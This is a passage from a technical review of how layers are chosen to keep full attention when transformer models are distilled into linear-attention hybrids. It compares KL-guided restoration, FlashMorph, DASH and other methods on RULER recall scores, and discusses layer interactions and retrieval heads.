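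Their remedy, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on tokens that have a large long-short difference and that a strong model predicts well with the full context. Across a range of models, LongPPL on the government reports had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench (lower perplexity, better scores), while ordinary perplexity had almost none. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a wider dispute over whether perplexity predicts performance on long texts. Low perplexity on short texts reliably predicts good results on short tasks, but several groups found that this relation does not hold for long texts. The survey credits LongPPL and other work with restoring perplexity as a useful measure.

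Ten per cent of tokens is far more than one in 200. But because the cut-off is only 64 tokens, many of them may depend on text just a few hundred tokens back, which a sliding window of 2,048 would still cover. For layer selection, the cut-off should match the reach of the substitute.

In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the minimum context a prediction needs. They took positions in long documents where a model predicts the next token correctly and confidently, then extended the visible context backwards until the model could do so again. In 75–80% of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough. They conclude that perplexity and the usual training objectives are skewed towards short-range dependencies.

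That test only requires the top token to be right. When Vakilian and colleagues required the model's whole probability distribution to match the one it gives with full context, the model often needed considerably more text. KL divergence also compares whole distributions, so it probably detects more long-range information in ordinary text than the 75–80% figure suggests.

Some of that information may have little to do with looking things up. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) measures how predictions change when a long-context model's visible context doubles, starting from 2,000 tokens. In almost all settings, more than 40% of tokens became more likely, and they always outnumbered the tokens that became less likely. These counts include tiny improvements, so they are consistent with the finding that few tokens gain much. They suggest that distant text helps many predictions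 slightly, perhaps by indicating the topic or style. A layer that picks up such clues could have a good restoration score on long documents without being able to find a pass key.

### The length of the scored text

A token can depend only on text in its own sequence, so the sequence length limits the distances a score can test. Li and colleagues don't state theirs, but they almost certainly trained on 4,096-token sequences and presumably measured the scores at the same length. They follow the recipe in *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025), which has two versions of the KL stage. One uses 96 sequences of 512 tokens per step (49,152 tokens), and the other uses 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens (131,072 tokens). Li and colleagues trained on 600 million tokens over 4,550 steps, or about 131,900 tokens per step, which closely matches the second version.

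A token in such a sequence has about 2,000 earlier tokens on average. Many web pages are shorter than 4,096 tokens, so if the training data joins several pages into one sequence, as is common, much of the earlier text is unrelated. The scores therefore test recall over hundreds or a few thousand tokens. That range was apparently enough for simple retrieval, since Li and colleagues' Qwen hybrid still found a single needle almost every time at 65,536 tokens. It may not be enough to identify every layer that matters at greater lengths.

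Goldstein and colleagues found that models distilled on 512-token sequences recovered most of the teacher's benchmark performance but made poor use of context. They first fixed this with a further stage on 16,384-token sequences, and later found that distilling at 4,096 tokens largely removed the need for that stage. In their June paper, Lan and colleagues distil their Qwen3 hybrids on 512-token sequences and then fine-tune them on 16,000-token ones. If they also ran the retraining for KL-guided selection at 512 tokens, the selection scores could not have measured recall over longer distances. That might partly explain the method's weak results on Qwen3, although it did well there with GDN.

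### Layers near the output

KL divergence falls when the student's probabilities move closer to the teacher's, even if the only change is in how confident the student is or how it divides probability between two near-synonyms. Late layers are well placed to adjust such details because their output passes through only a few more blocks before the prediction. Restoring one could therefore correct small errors at nearly every position, as layer B does in the example.

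Layers 32 and 33 of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, rank second and third by KL-guided restoration. They are also in the top seven of both bypass rankings based on ordinary text. But in the five bypass rankings based on recall tasks, layer 32 ranks between 19th and 35th and layer 33 between 17th and 35th. So these layers seem to rank high because the measurement uses ordinary text, whether the researchers restore them or bypass them.

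KL-guided restoration doesn't simply favor the layers closest to the output. It ranks Qwen2.5-3B's last two layers low, and in the June rankings for Qwen3-1.7B the last of the 28 layers comes 27th with both GDN and GLA. Layers 32 and 33 may not be poor choices, since a hybrid needs good local prediction too. At the 12.5% budget, they are part of a set that scores higher on RULER than evenly spaced layers or the sets chosen by any of the bypass rankings. The other layers in the set could account for that result, and Li and colleagues don't report a hybrid that differs from theirs only in these two layers.

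### Ordinary text against recall tasks

The best argument for using ordinary text is that KL-guided selection, which uses no retrieval data, produces hybrids with better recall than those whose layers Li and colleagues chose with synthetic recall tasks. The table gives RULER scores at the smallest budget and averages over all four budgets (12.5%, 25%, 33% and 50% of layers), computed from their results.

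| Ranking | Scored on | Llama, 12.5% | Llama, average | Qwen, 12.5% | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration, KL divergence | ordinary text | 0.573 | 0.750 | 0.662 | 0.826 |
| Bypass, alias chains | recall task | 0.462 | 0.617 | 0.437 | 0.671 |
| Bypass, adding values | recall task | 0.368 | 0.616 | 0.542 | 0.682 |
| Bypass, dictionary lookup | recall task | 0.203 | 0.556 | 0.254 | 0.647 |
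| Bypass, common words | recall task | 0.313 | 0.546 | 0.290 | 0.583 |
| Bypass, perplexity | ordinary text | 0.377 | 0.527 | 0.413 | 0.578 |
| Bypass, final vectors | ordinary text | 0.315 | 0.491 | 0.383 | 0.535 |
| Bypass, variable tracking | recall task | 0.184 | 0.393 | 0.292 | 0.512 |
| Even spacing | – | 0.459 | 0.554 | 0.441 | 0.645 |

KL-guided selection, in the top row, uses ordinary text and restoration with retraining, while the recall-task rankings come from bypass without retraining. The comparison therefore shows that the whole KL-guided procedure beats bypass with recall tasks, but not that ordinary text is better for scoring, because restoration with a recall task might do better still.

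Comparing the bypass rankings with one another removes most of this difference. In this comparison, the three tasks that require looking up a key give better average results in both models than perplexity or final vectors on ordinary text. Counting common words does about as well as perplexity, and variable tracking does worst.

This last result is surprising because RULER itself includes variable tracking, which might be expected to favor that ranking. The scoring may be at fault, because Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model named the exact set of variables. If an intact 3-billion-parameter model rarely does this, it has little accuracy to lose, and the order of many layers is close to random. The model needs to be able to do the recall task, and the score needs to fall gradually when a layer matters.

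### Changing the text with the method held fixed

A cleaner test comes from Lan and colleagues' June method, FlashMorph, which learns a gate for every layer at once while all the model's weights stay frozen. They ran it on Qwen3-0.6B in two versions. One learned the gates from ordinary text with a language-modelling objective. The other used web text of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens with ten pass keys hidden at different depths, and the model had to repeat all ten at the end. Each pass key was a sequence of 32 random words such as "xray" and "whiskey", so nearly every word of the answer required retrieval, whereas most tokens in ordinary text don't need it.

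| Substitute | RULER, gates learned from ordinary text | RULER, gates learned from pass keys |
|---|---|---|
| GLA | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| GDN | 61.6 | 64.7 |

The pass keys helped with both substitutes, by 1.8 and 3.1 points. These gains are modest, and without repeated runs it is hard to say how much is noise. Some of the gain may also come from the pass keys' similarity to the needle tests that make up most of RULER.

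The pass-key version changes the text, the objective and the scored tokens all at once. It compares the gated model's internal vectors with those of the original model, and only at the answer tokens. The choice of tokens may matter as much as the choice of text, because a pass-key prompt is mostly ordinary web text, and averaging over all its tokens would bring back much of the dilution.

Both versions beat KL-guided selection. If the evaluations in Lan and colleagues' two papers are comparable, the version trained on ordinary text scores about four to five points higher than the KL-guided Qwen3-0.6B hybrids in the earlier table. At this scale, the selection method seems to matter at least as much as the text.

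When the substitute is GDN, the pass-key version does only slightly better than KL-guided selection on real documents. Its average accuracy on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE is 62.1% against 60.6% in the 0.6B model, and 70.2% against 69.6% in the 1.7B model. On FDA alone, KL-guided selection does slightly better in the smaller model, with 72.8% against 71.3%. Ordinary text can evidently be used to choose good layers for recall when the substitute is suitable.

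A simple experiment would isolate the effect of the text on restoration scores. Li and colleagues' procedure produces one trained network for each restored layer. They could measure each network's KL divergence on the answer tokens of retrieval prompts as well as on held-out web pages, then build a hybrid from each ranking. The training would be identical, and the only extra work before building the second hybrid would be a few forward passes per layer. A third measurement, on the web-page tokens with a large long-short difference, would show whether ordinary text becomes a better guide once the local tokens are left out. For KL divergence, one could also pick the tokens as Vakilian and colleagues do, by comparing the teacher's whole distribution with and without distant context, which doesn't require knowing the actual next token.

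### The short-prompt control

Tang and colleagues' window method scores only the answers to long prompts, which avoids most of the dilution from local text. Some dilution remains because answers also contain words that need no retrieval. Their calibration answers had at least 20 tokens each. If only one token in 20 depended on distant text, the highest layer score, 0.011, would correspond to a gain of 0.22 nats on that token.

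Some layers may also score high because the model is sensitive to any disturbance there. Tang and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the scoring with prompts of 1,500 tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of only 0.306, and their top nine layers had three in common, where chance alone would give 2.25. The differences on long prompts were also 85.6 times as large. Tang and colleagues conclude that their scores reflect long-range attention rather than generic sensitivity.

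The control can't support that conclusion. The window is 2,048 tokens long, so lifting it in a 1,500-token prompt doesn't change what any layer can read. Tang and colleagues themselves note that the two kinds of attention are equivalent at this length. The short-prompt scores should therefore be exactly zero. Any differences presumably come from rounding, since code for the two kinds of attention may add numbers in a different order. A ranking based on rounding errors would correlate weakly with almost any other ranking, whatever the long-prompt scores measure.

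The control shows that the long-prompt scores aren't rounding errors and that they depend on the window hiding text, but it doesn't test how the layers respond when the hidden text is irrelevant. Hiding irrelevant text still changes a layer's output, because the attention that went to distant tokens goes to nearby ones instead. If the model is sensitive to changes at that depth, the answer loss may rise even though no useful information was lost.

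### A control in which the window matters

A better control would keep the prompts long and change only the position of the evidence. Take a prompt of 24,000 tokens with a question at the end. In the far version, the fact that answers the question is near the beginning. In the near version, the same fact is in the last 1,000 tokens, and the text it displaced fills the gap. The window hides about as much text in both versions, but only in the far version does it hide the answer from the tokens of the question. The measure of interest is the difference between the two scores:

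$$D_\ell = \Delta_\ell^{\text{far}} - \Delta_\ell^{\text{near}}.$$

Suppose layer 12 scores 0.010 on the far version and 0.001 on the near one, while layer 20 scores 0.011 and 0.009. Layer 20 ranks first by the ordinary score, but it gets most of that score on the near version too, where nothing important is out of reach. $D_\ell$, the far score minus the near score, is 0.009 for layer 12 and 0.002 for layer 20.

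The near version may be so easy that the model's loss is close to zero with every layer windowed. Restoring a layer could then barely lower the loss, and all the near scores would be small for that reason alone. The researchers would need questions that leave room for improvement in both versions.

They should also check how reliable each ranking is by splitting the examples in half and ranking the layers separately on each half. A low correlation between two rankings means little if either one changes a lot from one half to the other. Tang and colleagues' long-prompt ranking would probably be stable, since far fewer examples gave mostly the same layers, but the short-prompt ranking might well not be.

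A further test could separate sensitivity from lost information more directly. Instead of lifting the window in layer $\ell$, the researchers could add random changes to that layer's output, equal in size to the change that lifting the window causes, and measure how much the answer loss changes. If random changes affect the loss as much as lifting the window does, the layer's score probably reflects sensitivity. If they have little effect, the content of the distant text must matter.

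### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Even a perfect version of this control would cover only part of retrieval, because Tang and colleagues' window applies only to the prompt. A pass key can reach the answer in two ways. The answer tokens can attend to it directly, which one could call the read-out. Alternatively, the information can first move to other tokens in the prompt, for instance when the question's tokens attend to the passage that answers it and store its content.

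The window restricts only the second route, except when the model predicts the first answer token. In the usual implementation, the model predicts that token from the last token of the prompt, which is still subject to the window. If answers have at least 20 tokens, the first token makes up at most a twentieth of the scored tokens.

Scores of this kind suit Tang and colleagues' own hybrids, which generate answers in the same way, but not hybrids with linear attention. Li and colleagues' linear layers stay linear throughout, so an answer token can attend directly to distant text only in the layers that keep full attention. KL-guided scores cover both routes because the substitutes act on every token. FlashMorph's scores also cover both because its linear branches are active at the answer tokens.

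The results on LongMemEval are consistent with a largely intact read-out. Tang and colleagues' hybrid answered 96.4% of the questions about something the assistant had said in a single session, but only 39.1% of those that combine several sessions, where the model may need to relate distant parts of the prompt to each other. However, the multi-session questions are probably harder for the original model too, and Tang and colleagues don't break down that model's score by question type.

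The restriction to the prompt may also help explain why their method chose mostly layers in the first half of Qwen3-4B, while KL-guided selection on the smaller Qwen3 models favoured layers 16 to 21 of 28. Gathering information within the prompt may happen earlier in the network than reading it out. This is only a guess, since the studies differ in other ways.

Anyone with the same code could test this by scoring each layer three times, with the window applied to the prompt only, to the answer only, and to both. In the answer-only version, the model would read the prompt with full attention in every layer, then generate the answer with a window in all layers but one. Layers that score high in this version would be candidates for the read-out, while layers that score high only in the prompt-only version would be moving information around before the answer begins.

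## From single-layer scores to a set of layers that work together

To build a hybrid, an engineer has to turn a list of single-layer scores into a set of $K$ layers. The usual rule keeps the $K$ layers with the highest scores. This gives the best set if the values of single layers add up:

$$v(S) \approx \sum_{l\in S} v(\{l\}).$$

The interaction between two layers $a$ and $b$ measures how far a pair departs from this:

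$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}).$$

If $I(a,b)$ is negative, the layers are redundant, and restoring both gains less than the sum of their single-layer scores. If it is positive, they have synergy, and restoring both gains more than that sum. In the two-layer toy networks, the interaction is −1 where either layer suffices and +1 where both are needed.

With only two layers, the interaction also equals a layer's removal score minus its restoration score, because $r(a) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\}) = v(\{a\}) + I(a,b)$. In a deeper network, this difference combines the layer's interactions with all the other layers, so it can show that the layer interacts but not with which layers.

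Some redundancy arises simply because KL divergence can't fall below zero. If a fully converted network starts at 0.80 and restoring any one of ten layers lowers it by 0.20, restoring all ten can't lower it by 2.00. The ranking still holds if every set falls short of its summed single-layer reductions by about the same amount, but it can become unreliable when some layers overlap much more than others.

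### A best pair without the best layer

The next example, again with invented numbers, has three layers. The KL divergence is 0.60 after full conversion and zero once all three layers have been restored.

| Layers restored | Value $v$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | |
| 2 | 0.20 | |
| 3 | 0.15 | |
| 1 and 2 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| all three | 0.60 | |

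Suppose layer 2 computes what to look up and layer 3 retrieves it, while layer 1 does both steps roughly on its own. If we can keep two layers, the top-$K$ rule picks layers 1 and 2, for a gain of 0.35. The best pair is layers 2 and 3, which gains 0.50, even though layer 1 is the best single layer. No ranking can give both the best single layer and the best pair here, because its top two layers always include its top layer.

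Scoring the layers again after each choice doesn't necessarily help. An engineer who starts from the fully converted network restores layer 1 first, then finds that layer 2 adds slightly more than layer 3, and ends up with the same poor pair, layers 1 and 2. Starting from the intact model and converting one layer at a time happens to find the best pair. Converting layer 1 lowers recall by 0.10, compared with 0.26 for layer 2 and 0.25 for layer 3, so layer 1 is converted first, leaving layers 2 and 3. But if only one layer can be kept, this procedure then converts layer 3 and keeps layer 2, although keeping layer 1 alone would give better recall.

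### Averaging over orders of restoration

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides a joint gain among the members of a group. Applied to layers, it imagines restoring them one by one in a random order. A layer's Shapley value is its average contribution at the moment it returns:

$$\phi_l = \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_\pi(l)\cup\{l\}) - v(P_\pi(l))\Big],$$

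where $\pi$ runs over all orders of the $L$ layers and $P_\pi(l)$ is the set of layers that come before $l$. If $l$ comes first, the term in brackets is its restoration score. If it comes last, the term is its removal score. The Shapley value averages these two extremes with everything in between, and the values of all the layers add up exactly to $v(N)$.

In the three-layer example, layer 1 contributes 0.30 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.15 right after layer 2, 0.19 right after layer 3, and 0.10 in the two orders where it comes last. The average, 0.19, is its Shapley value. The same calculation gives 0.22 for layer 2 and 0.19 for layer 3. Because layers 1 and 3 tie, Shapley values don't distinguish the best pair from one that gains 0.15 less. They divide each interaction among the layers involved and give one number per layer, so they don't show which layers work well together.

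The Shapley value also averages a layer's contribution over combinations of layers that the hybrid will never have. In a hybrid with nine full-attention layers, each one always has eight others alongside it, but the Shapley value gives equal weight to having none, eight or thirty-five.

An exact calculation for 36 layers would require evaluating all $2^{36}$ sets of layers, about 69 billion. Sampling 100 random orders requires about 3,600 networks, or about 2.5 trillion training tokens if each network trains on 700 million. Sampling would be feasible with Tang and colleagues' training-free windows, taking roughly 100 GPU hours on their hardware. None of the selection methods compared here does this calculation.

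### Spacing the layers out

When Yang and colleagues developed SMART, they found that taking the layers with the highest sensitivity scores often gave a suboptimal hybrid, so they added a rule about position. As Li and colleagues summarise it, SMART first selects high-scoring layers near the input and the output. It then considers only sets that spread the remaining layers almost evenly over the depth, and picks the one with the highest total score.

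Within those limits, SMART still adds up single-layer scores. Its spacing rule assumes that neighbouring layers are redundant instead of measuring whether they are. That may often be true, since adjacent layers receive similar inputs, but the scores don't test it, and the rule would separate neighbours that work well together.

### Scoring again after each choice

Greedy re-scoring instead measures some of the interactions between layers. In *Distill-then-Replace*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a linear substitute for every layer to reproduce the original layer's output. Starting from the intact model, they try converting each layer separately, measure accuracy on validation questions for one task, and make the least harmful conversion permanent. They then retest all the remaining layers with that conversion in place, and repeat. Converting 10 of 28 layers takes 28 + 27 + …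 + 19 = 235 evaluations. These evaluations involve no training, so continuing until all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B were linear took only 2.5 GPU hours.

Xia and colleagues compared re-scoring with a fixed ranking, converting ten layers in each case. Re-scoring reached 70.2% on PubMedQA (questions about biomedical abstracts), compared with 66.4% for the fixed ranking. It also did better on CommonsenseQA (64.8% to 61.3%) and on the yes/no questions of BoolQ (73.0% to 70.4%). They attribute the gap to interactions between layers, because converting one layer changes what the others need to do.

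The fixed ranking may have been poor, though. It uses linear probes, small classifiers that predict the task's answer from a layer's output, and layers are chosen for conversion if their substitute barely changes the probe's accuracy. Of the ten layers chosen this way, three, four and five also appear in the re-scored sets for the three tasks, where 3.6 would be expected by chance. Xia and colleagues also plot results for a more relevant ranking, based on the accuracy lost when each layer of the intact model is converted alone. Re-scoring clearly beats this ranking too, on two tasks and two models. But the inputs are short and the hybrids get no recovery training, so the result may not hold for long-range recall in a distilled model.

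Li and colleagues score every layer once and take the top $K$, although their name for the method, "greedy addition", suggests that they re-score after each choice. Re-scoring with their retraining procedure would mean training 36 + 35 + … + 28 = 288 networks on a total of about 200 billion tokens to choose nine layers of Qwen2.5-3B.

### Clusters and near-ties

The clusters in Li and colleagues' selections may arise because neighbouring layers do similar work. Restoring either layer alone then gives about the same gain, so both rank high, but restoring the second adds little once the first is restored. The neighbours may instead contribute different things, in which case the cluster is worth keeping.

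Their five-layer set for Qwen2.5-3B looks wasteful. It consists of layers 20, 21, 22, 32 and 33, with none from the first half of the network. The highest-ranked layers from that half, 17 and 5, come seventh and ninth.

Sets that differ by one layer often perform almost equally well. Swapping the candidates for the last place in the Qwen set changed the RULER score by less than 0.01. A difference that small could easily come from variation between training runs, so the results only weakly determine exactly which layers belong in the set. But some swaps matter much more. In Llama, replacing layer 10 with layer 15 raised the score by almost 0.2.

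Much larger changes to the selection can also leave the score almost unchanged. Lan and colleagues compared several selections for Qwen3-1.7B with GLA as the substitute. FlashMorph chose layers 1, 3, 11, 13, 14, 16 and 21, and its successor FlashMorph2 chose 2, 6, 11, 16, 19, 20 and 21. The two sets share only three layers, but the hybrids score 67.1 and 67.3 on RULER. The KL-guided set shares four layers with FlashMorph2's and scores 50.9. Both high-scoring sets have a couple of layers near the input, a few in the middle, and layer 21. A hybrid seems to need full attention in certain regions of the network, but any of several layers within a region will often work.

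### Searching over whole sets with PostNAS and DASH

PostNAS, the search method behind Nvidia's Jet-Nemotron models, evaluates sets of layers directly. It trains a supernet, a single network in which every layer can run with either type of attention and many hybrids share the same weights. A beam search then builds sets of full-attention layers for a particular task, keeping several promising partial sets at each step so that one early mistake doesn't decide the result. The supernet removes the need to train each candidate separately, but training it takes about 50 billion tokens. The figure of 200 billion that also appears in the literature covers all of Jet-Nemotron's search stages, which settle other design choices as well.

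Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, replace the discrete choice with a blend. At every layer the network computes both full attention and a GDN substitute and adds them in adjustable proportions. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda \sum_l p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of full attention at layer $l$ and $\lambda$ is the price of using it. All other weights stay frozen. The blended output of one layer feeds into the next, so the gain from raising $p_{20}$ depends on the current shares everywhere else. At the end, each layer takes whichever option has the larger share.

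A blend can work well even when neither of its parts would work alone, so proportions close to one half are risky. DASH gradually pushes each layer's proportions towards one option during the search. It doesn't fix the number of full-attention layers in advance, so the engineer has to try different values of $\lambda$ until about the right number remains. Each run takes 12.3 million tokens and about 20 minutes on one GPU. Chen, Zhang and colleagues made about 50 runs for their main results.

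They also used their own pipeline to distill hybrids with the layer sets that Li and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-3B, using 300 million tokens for every hybrid. The table gives RULER scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Full-attention layers (of 36) | Even spacing | KL-guided | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 | 58.1 | 72.5 |
| 9 | 65.2 | 85.5 | 86.4 |
| 18 | 78.0 | 90.6 | 90.8 |

Searching over whole sets scores 14 points higher than using single-layer scores with five layers, one point higher with nine, and almost no higher with eighteen. This would be expected if the top-$K$ rule selects redundant layers. Two redundant layers out of five are a serious loss, but a set of eighteen has room for both the overlapping layers and those they would have displaced. Longer training also makes up for part of a bad choice. With 600 million tokens of distillation, DASH's five-layer hybrid scores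 73.0, compared with the 66.2 that Li and colleagues report for theirs.

DASH can also include a third option for each layer, a 512-token window that counts as an eighth of a full-attention layer. At nearly equal budgets, this adds another 0.5 to 1.0 points.

### FlashMorph's gates

FlashMorph also blends the two kinds of attention. Each layer has a gate $\alpha_l$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the full-attention output, while the linear output is multiplied by $1-\alpha_l$. All gates start at 1. The loss is the squared distance between the blended and original outputs, averaged over the $L$ layers, plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the gates. After 250 training steps, the $K$ layers with the largest gates keep full attention.

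Lan and colleagues argue in the June paper that training the gates together accounts for redundancy and complementarity between layers. Their November paper makes this doubtful. It describes both branches at every layer as receiving the original model's vectors, so no gate affects any other layer's input. The loss then splits into separate terms. Write $d_l$ for the average squared distance between the linear and the full-attention output at layer $l$. The part of the loss that contains $\alpha_l$ is

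$$\frac{(1-\alpha_l)^2 d_l}{L} + \lambda\alpha_l,$$

which is smallest at $\alpha_l = 1 - \lambda L/(2d_l)$, or at zero if that is negative. With 28 layers and their default $\lambda$ of 0.1, a layer with $d_l = 14$ gets a gate of 0.9, one with $d_l = 2.8$ gets 0.5, and one below 1.4 gets 0. No other layer appears in the formula. The gates would simply rank the layers by how badly each substitute imitates its original, which is a single-layer score computed for all layers at once.

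The June paper can also be read as letting each blended output flow on to the next layer, in which case the gates would interact. Either way, FlashMorph doesn't always beat one-at-a-time scoring. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Lan and colleagues compared it with HALO, a method from Chen, Thai and colleagues that swaps single layers in the intact model. In one needle test, HALO's hybrid found 94.8% of needles at 32K tokens and FlashMorph's found 70.2%. At 256K, the figures were 27.6% and 9.6%. FlashMorph had higher average accuracy on SQuAD, FDA and SWDE, at 52.1% against 46.3%.

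### FlashMorph2 and its ablation

FlashMorph2 evaluates actual hybrids. It gives every layer a score, adds random noise to the scores, and puts full attention in the $K$ layers with the highest noisy scores. The resulting hybrid processes ordinary text from end to end, so each layer reads the vectors that the hybrid itself produces. The method trains both the scores and the network's weights to reduce the hybrid's KL divergence from the original model. A layer's score rises if more full attention there would lower this loss by more than a weighted average over the layers. After 250 steps, the method selects the $K$ highest-scoring layers for full attention and discards the adapted weights. Recovery training then starts from the aligned substitutes.

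If the method draws one hybrid per step, it tests at most 250 of the 1.18 million possible seven-layer sets. It can still do better than a plain average over sets, because the draws increasingly favour layers that have done well. In the three-layer example with a budget of two, layer 2 has the highest average contribution, so its score should rise first. Once most of the sampled pairs contain layer 2, the tie between the Shapley values of layers 1 and 3 is broken, because layer 3 adds 0.30 when paired with layer 2 and layer 1 adds only 0.15.

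Lan and colleagues tested the two main ingredients, end-to-end computation and weight adaptation, in Qwen3-1.7B with GDN. When end-to-end computation is removed, the layers process the original model's vectors, and when weight adaptation is removed, the weights stay frozen during selection. All four hybrids in the table had the same recovery training.

| Selection method | Layers chosen (0–27) | RULER | LongBench |
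|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMorph2 | 6, 11, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 74.5 | 33.8 |
| Without end-to-end computation | 20, 21, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 | 44.9 | 28.1 |
| Without weight adaptation | 0, 1, 2, 11, 16, 21, 26 | 69.6 | 32.4 |
| Without either (FlashMorph) | 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 73.1 | 32.6 |

Without end-to-end computation, the selection places no full attention in the first twenty layers, and the RULER score falls more than 20 points below the 67.5 scored with evenly spaced layers. Lan and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from layer to layer, which the selection doesn't account for when every layer receives clean inputs.

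Freezing the weights has a milder effect in the opposite direction, replacing layers 6, 17, 19 and 20 with 0, 1, 2 and 26. Intact early layers probably help a network that hasn't adapted to its substitutes, because they keep distortions from spreading to later layers, but recovery training then removes much of that benefit. The frozen-weight version also scores lower than KL-guided selection (69.6 against 71.7), which evaluates layers one at a time but retrains before measuring. At least in this model, allowing for retraining seems to matter as much as evaluating whole sets of layers.

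Oddly, removing either ingredient alone does more damage than removing both. Lan and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary, but the last row, which has neither, differs in other ways too. FlashMorph chose its layers with pass-key prompts, while FlashMorph2 uses ordinary text, so the prompts may partly explain the good result without either ingredient.

DASH, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about the same techniques. In separate pilot runs on Qwen2.5-3B, neither updating the weights during the search nor using hard choices instead of blends gave consistent improvements. One difference is that DASH already computes everything end to end. Another is that it keeps full attention in layer 0 throughout the search, then makes that layer linear in the final model. This may prevent the frozen network from using its budget on layer 0, as FlashMorph2 did with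 frozen weights.

FlashMorph2 outscores FlashMorph on RULER in all six combinations of model and substitute, by 0.2 to 5.4 points and by 2.4 on average. A lead in all six is unlikely to be luck, but the average lead is smaller than the gap between two papers' scores for the same FlashMorph layers. For those layers in Qwen3-0.6B with GDN, the June paper reports 64.7 and the November paper 60.3. The test setup may differ, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.

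### One model, five selections

The appendices to Lan and colleagues' November paper list the layers that five methods choose for Qwen3-1.7B with GDN. The last column gives the average accuracy on six recall benchmarks based on real documents and questions. Lan and colleagues took the PostNAS layers from the paper by Chen, Thai and colleagues.

| Method | Layers chosen | RULER | Recall benchmarks |
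|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 2, 3, 6, 11, 14, 21, 25 | 68.7 | 51.6 |
| PostNAS | 0, 6, 9, 11, 19, 21, 25 | 69.7 | 51.9 |
| KL-guided | 6, 11, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 71.7 | 51.5 |
| FlashMorph | 1, 6, 11, 13, 14, 16, 21 | 73.1 | 51.8 |
| FlashMorph2 | 6, 11, 16, 17, 19, 20, 21 | 74.5 | 52.3 |
| Even spacing | regular intervals | 67.5 | 49.1 |

All five methods select layers 6, 11 and 21. Five random sets of seven layers would almost never share even one. The other four layers vary a great deal between methods, but all five hybrids score within 0.9 points of one another on the recall benchmarks.

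The KL-guided set differs from FlashMorph2's by one layer, 18 instead of 17, and scores 2.7 points lower on RULER. FlashMorph's set differs from FlashMorph2's by three layers but scores only 1.4 points lower. Each set has only one hybrid model, so the difference between layers 17 and 18 could be noise. PostNAS searches over whole sets but still scores lower than KL-guided selection on RULER, perhaps because it optimises for a particular task.

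FlashMorph2 selects layers 19, 20 and 21 in all six combinations of model and substitute. This is indirect evidence that these neighbours are not largely redundant, because a method that compares whole sets should otherwise have dropped at least one of them. It does drop layers 18 and 22, which KL-guided selection often adds to the same group. The cluster therefore seems partly useful and partly redundant, and SMART's spacing rule would probably break up the useful part.

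### Whether joint scores reveal mechanism

Methods that evaluate whole sets of layers are better for building hybrids, especially with few full-attention layers, but their scores are no easier to interpret as a description of the original model, and in one respect they are harder. Suppose layers 17 and 18 both retrieve pass keys in the original network. Restoring either one alone would lower the loss, so both would get high restoration scores. A good joint method would keep one and give the other a low score, because the second adds little once the first is restored. Treating the selected layers as a full list of retrieval layers would then miss one.

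A joint score also depends on how many layers will be kept. A layer that prepares information for another may be worth keeping only if there is room for both, although its function in the original model doesn't depend on that number. FlashMorph2 also adapts the weights during selection, so its scores partly reflect what the network can learn. Chen, Zhang and colleagues present DASH's selections as descriptive summaries, not as causal explanations of what the layers do.

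The agreement on layers 6, 11 and 21 is more interesting because the five methods use different losses, texts and surroundings. It makes these layers good candidates for direct tests in the original model. But the methods share the assumption that linear attention will fill the other layers, so they may all be detecting where linear attention fails rather than where retrieval happens.

We would learn more about how layers work together from interactions between pairs than from any list of single-layer scores. Tang and colleagues' windows would make these interactions fairly easy to measure. Qwen3-4B has 630 pairs of layers, so lifting the window in two layers at a time would take about 17 GPU hours on the same 64 examples. A strongly negative interaction would suggest that two layers can supply the same distant information, and a strongly positive one would suggest that the later layer depends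 on what the earlier one collected. Like the single-layer scores, these results would largely miss retrieval during the answer.

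## Whether high-ranked layers are where the original model does its retrieval

Five selection methods agree on layers 6, 11 and 21 of Qwen3-1.7B, but this doesn't show that the original model retrieves pass keys there. Testing that requires intervening in the original model. Researchers usually intervene on one attention head at a time, because heads in the same layer can have unrelated functions.

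### Heads that find and copy

The simplest known retrieval circuit takes two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and makes "Potter" the likely next token. This works only because a head in an earlier layer has already recorded, at the position of "Potter", that the preceding token was "Harry".

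Two years later, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu and colleagues looked for heads that do this kind of copying over long distances. On needle tests, they counted how often a head's strongest attention fell on the token the model was about to copy. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. Disabling these heads made the models miss the needle, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm.

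A third pattern, gather-and-aggregate, also takes two steps. Bick, Xing and Gu identified it in 2025 and build on it in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026). Suppose a prompt lists items with numbers, one per line, and asks for the number of scallops. A gather head copies both the word and the number from the line "scallops:50" into the vector of the line break that ends it. An aggregate head in a later layer then compares the question with all the line breaks, finds the one for scallops and reads out 50.

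A one-layer score can easily miss half of this mechanism. Gathering is local, since the word and the number are next to the line break, so a sliding window or a GDN layer may do it almost as well as full attention. If it does, the gathering layer's restoration and removal scores are both close to zero, even though the original model does part of its retrieval there. If the substitute gathers badly, both layers of the mechanism score low unless they are restored together, as in the two-step toy network.

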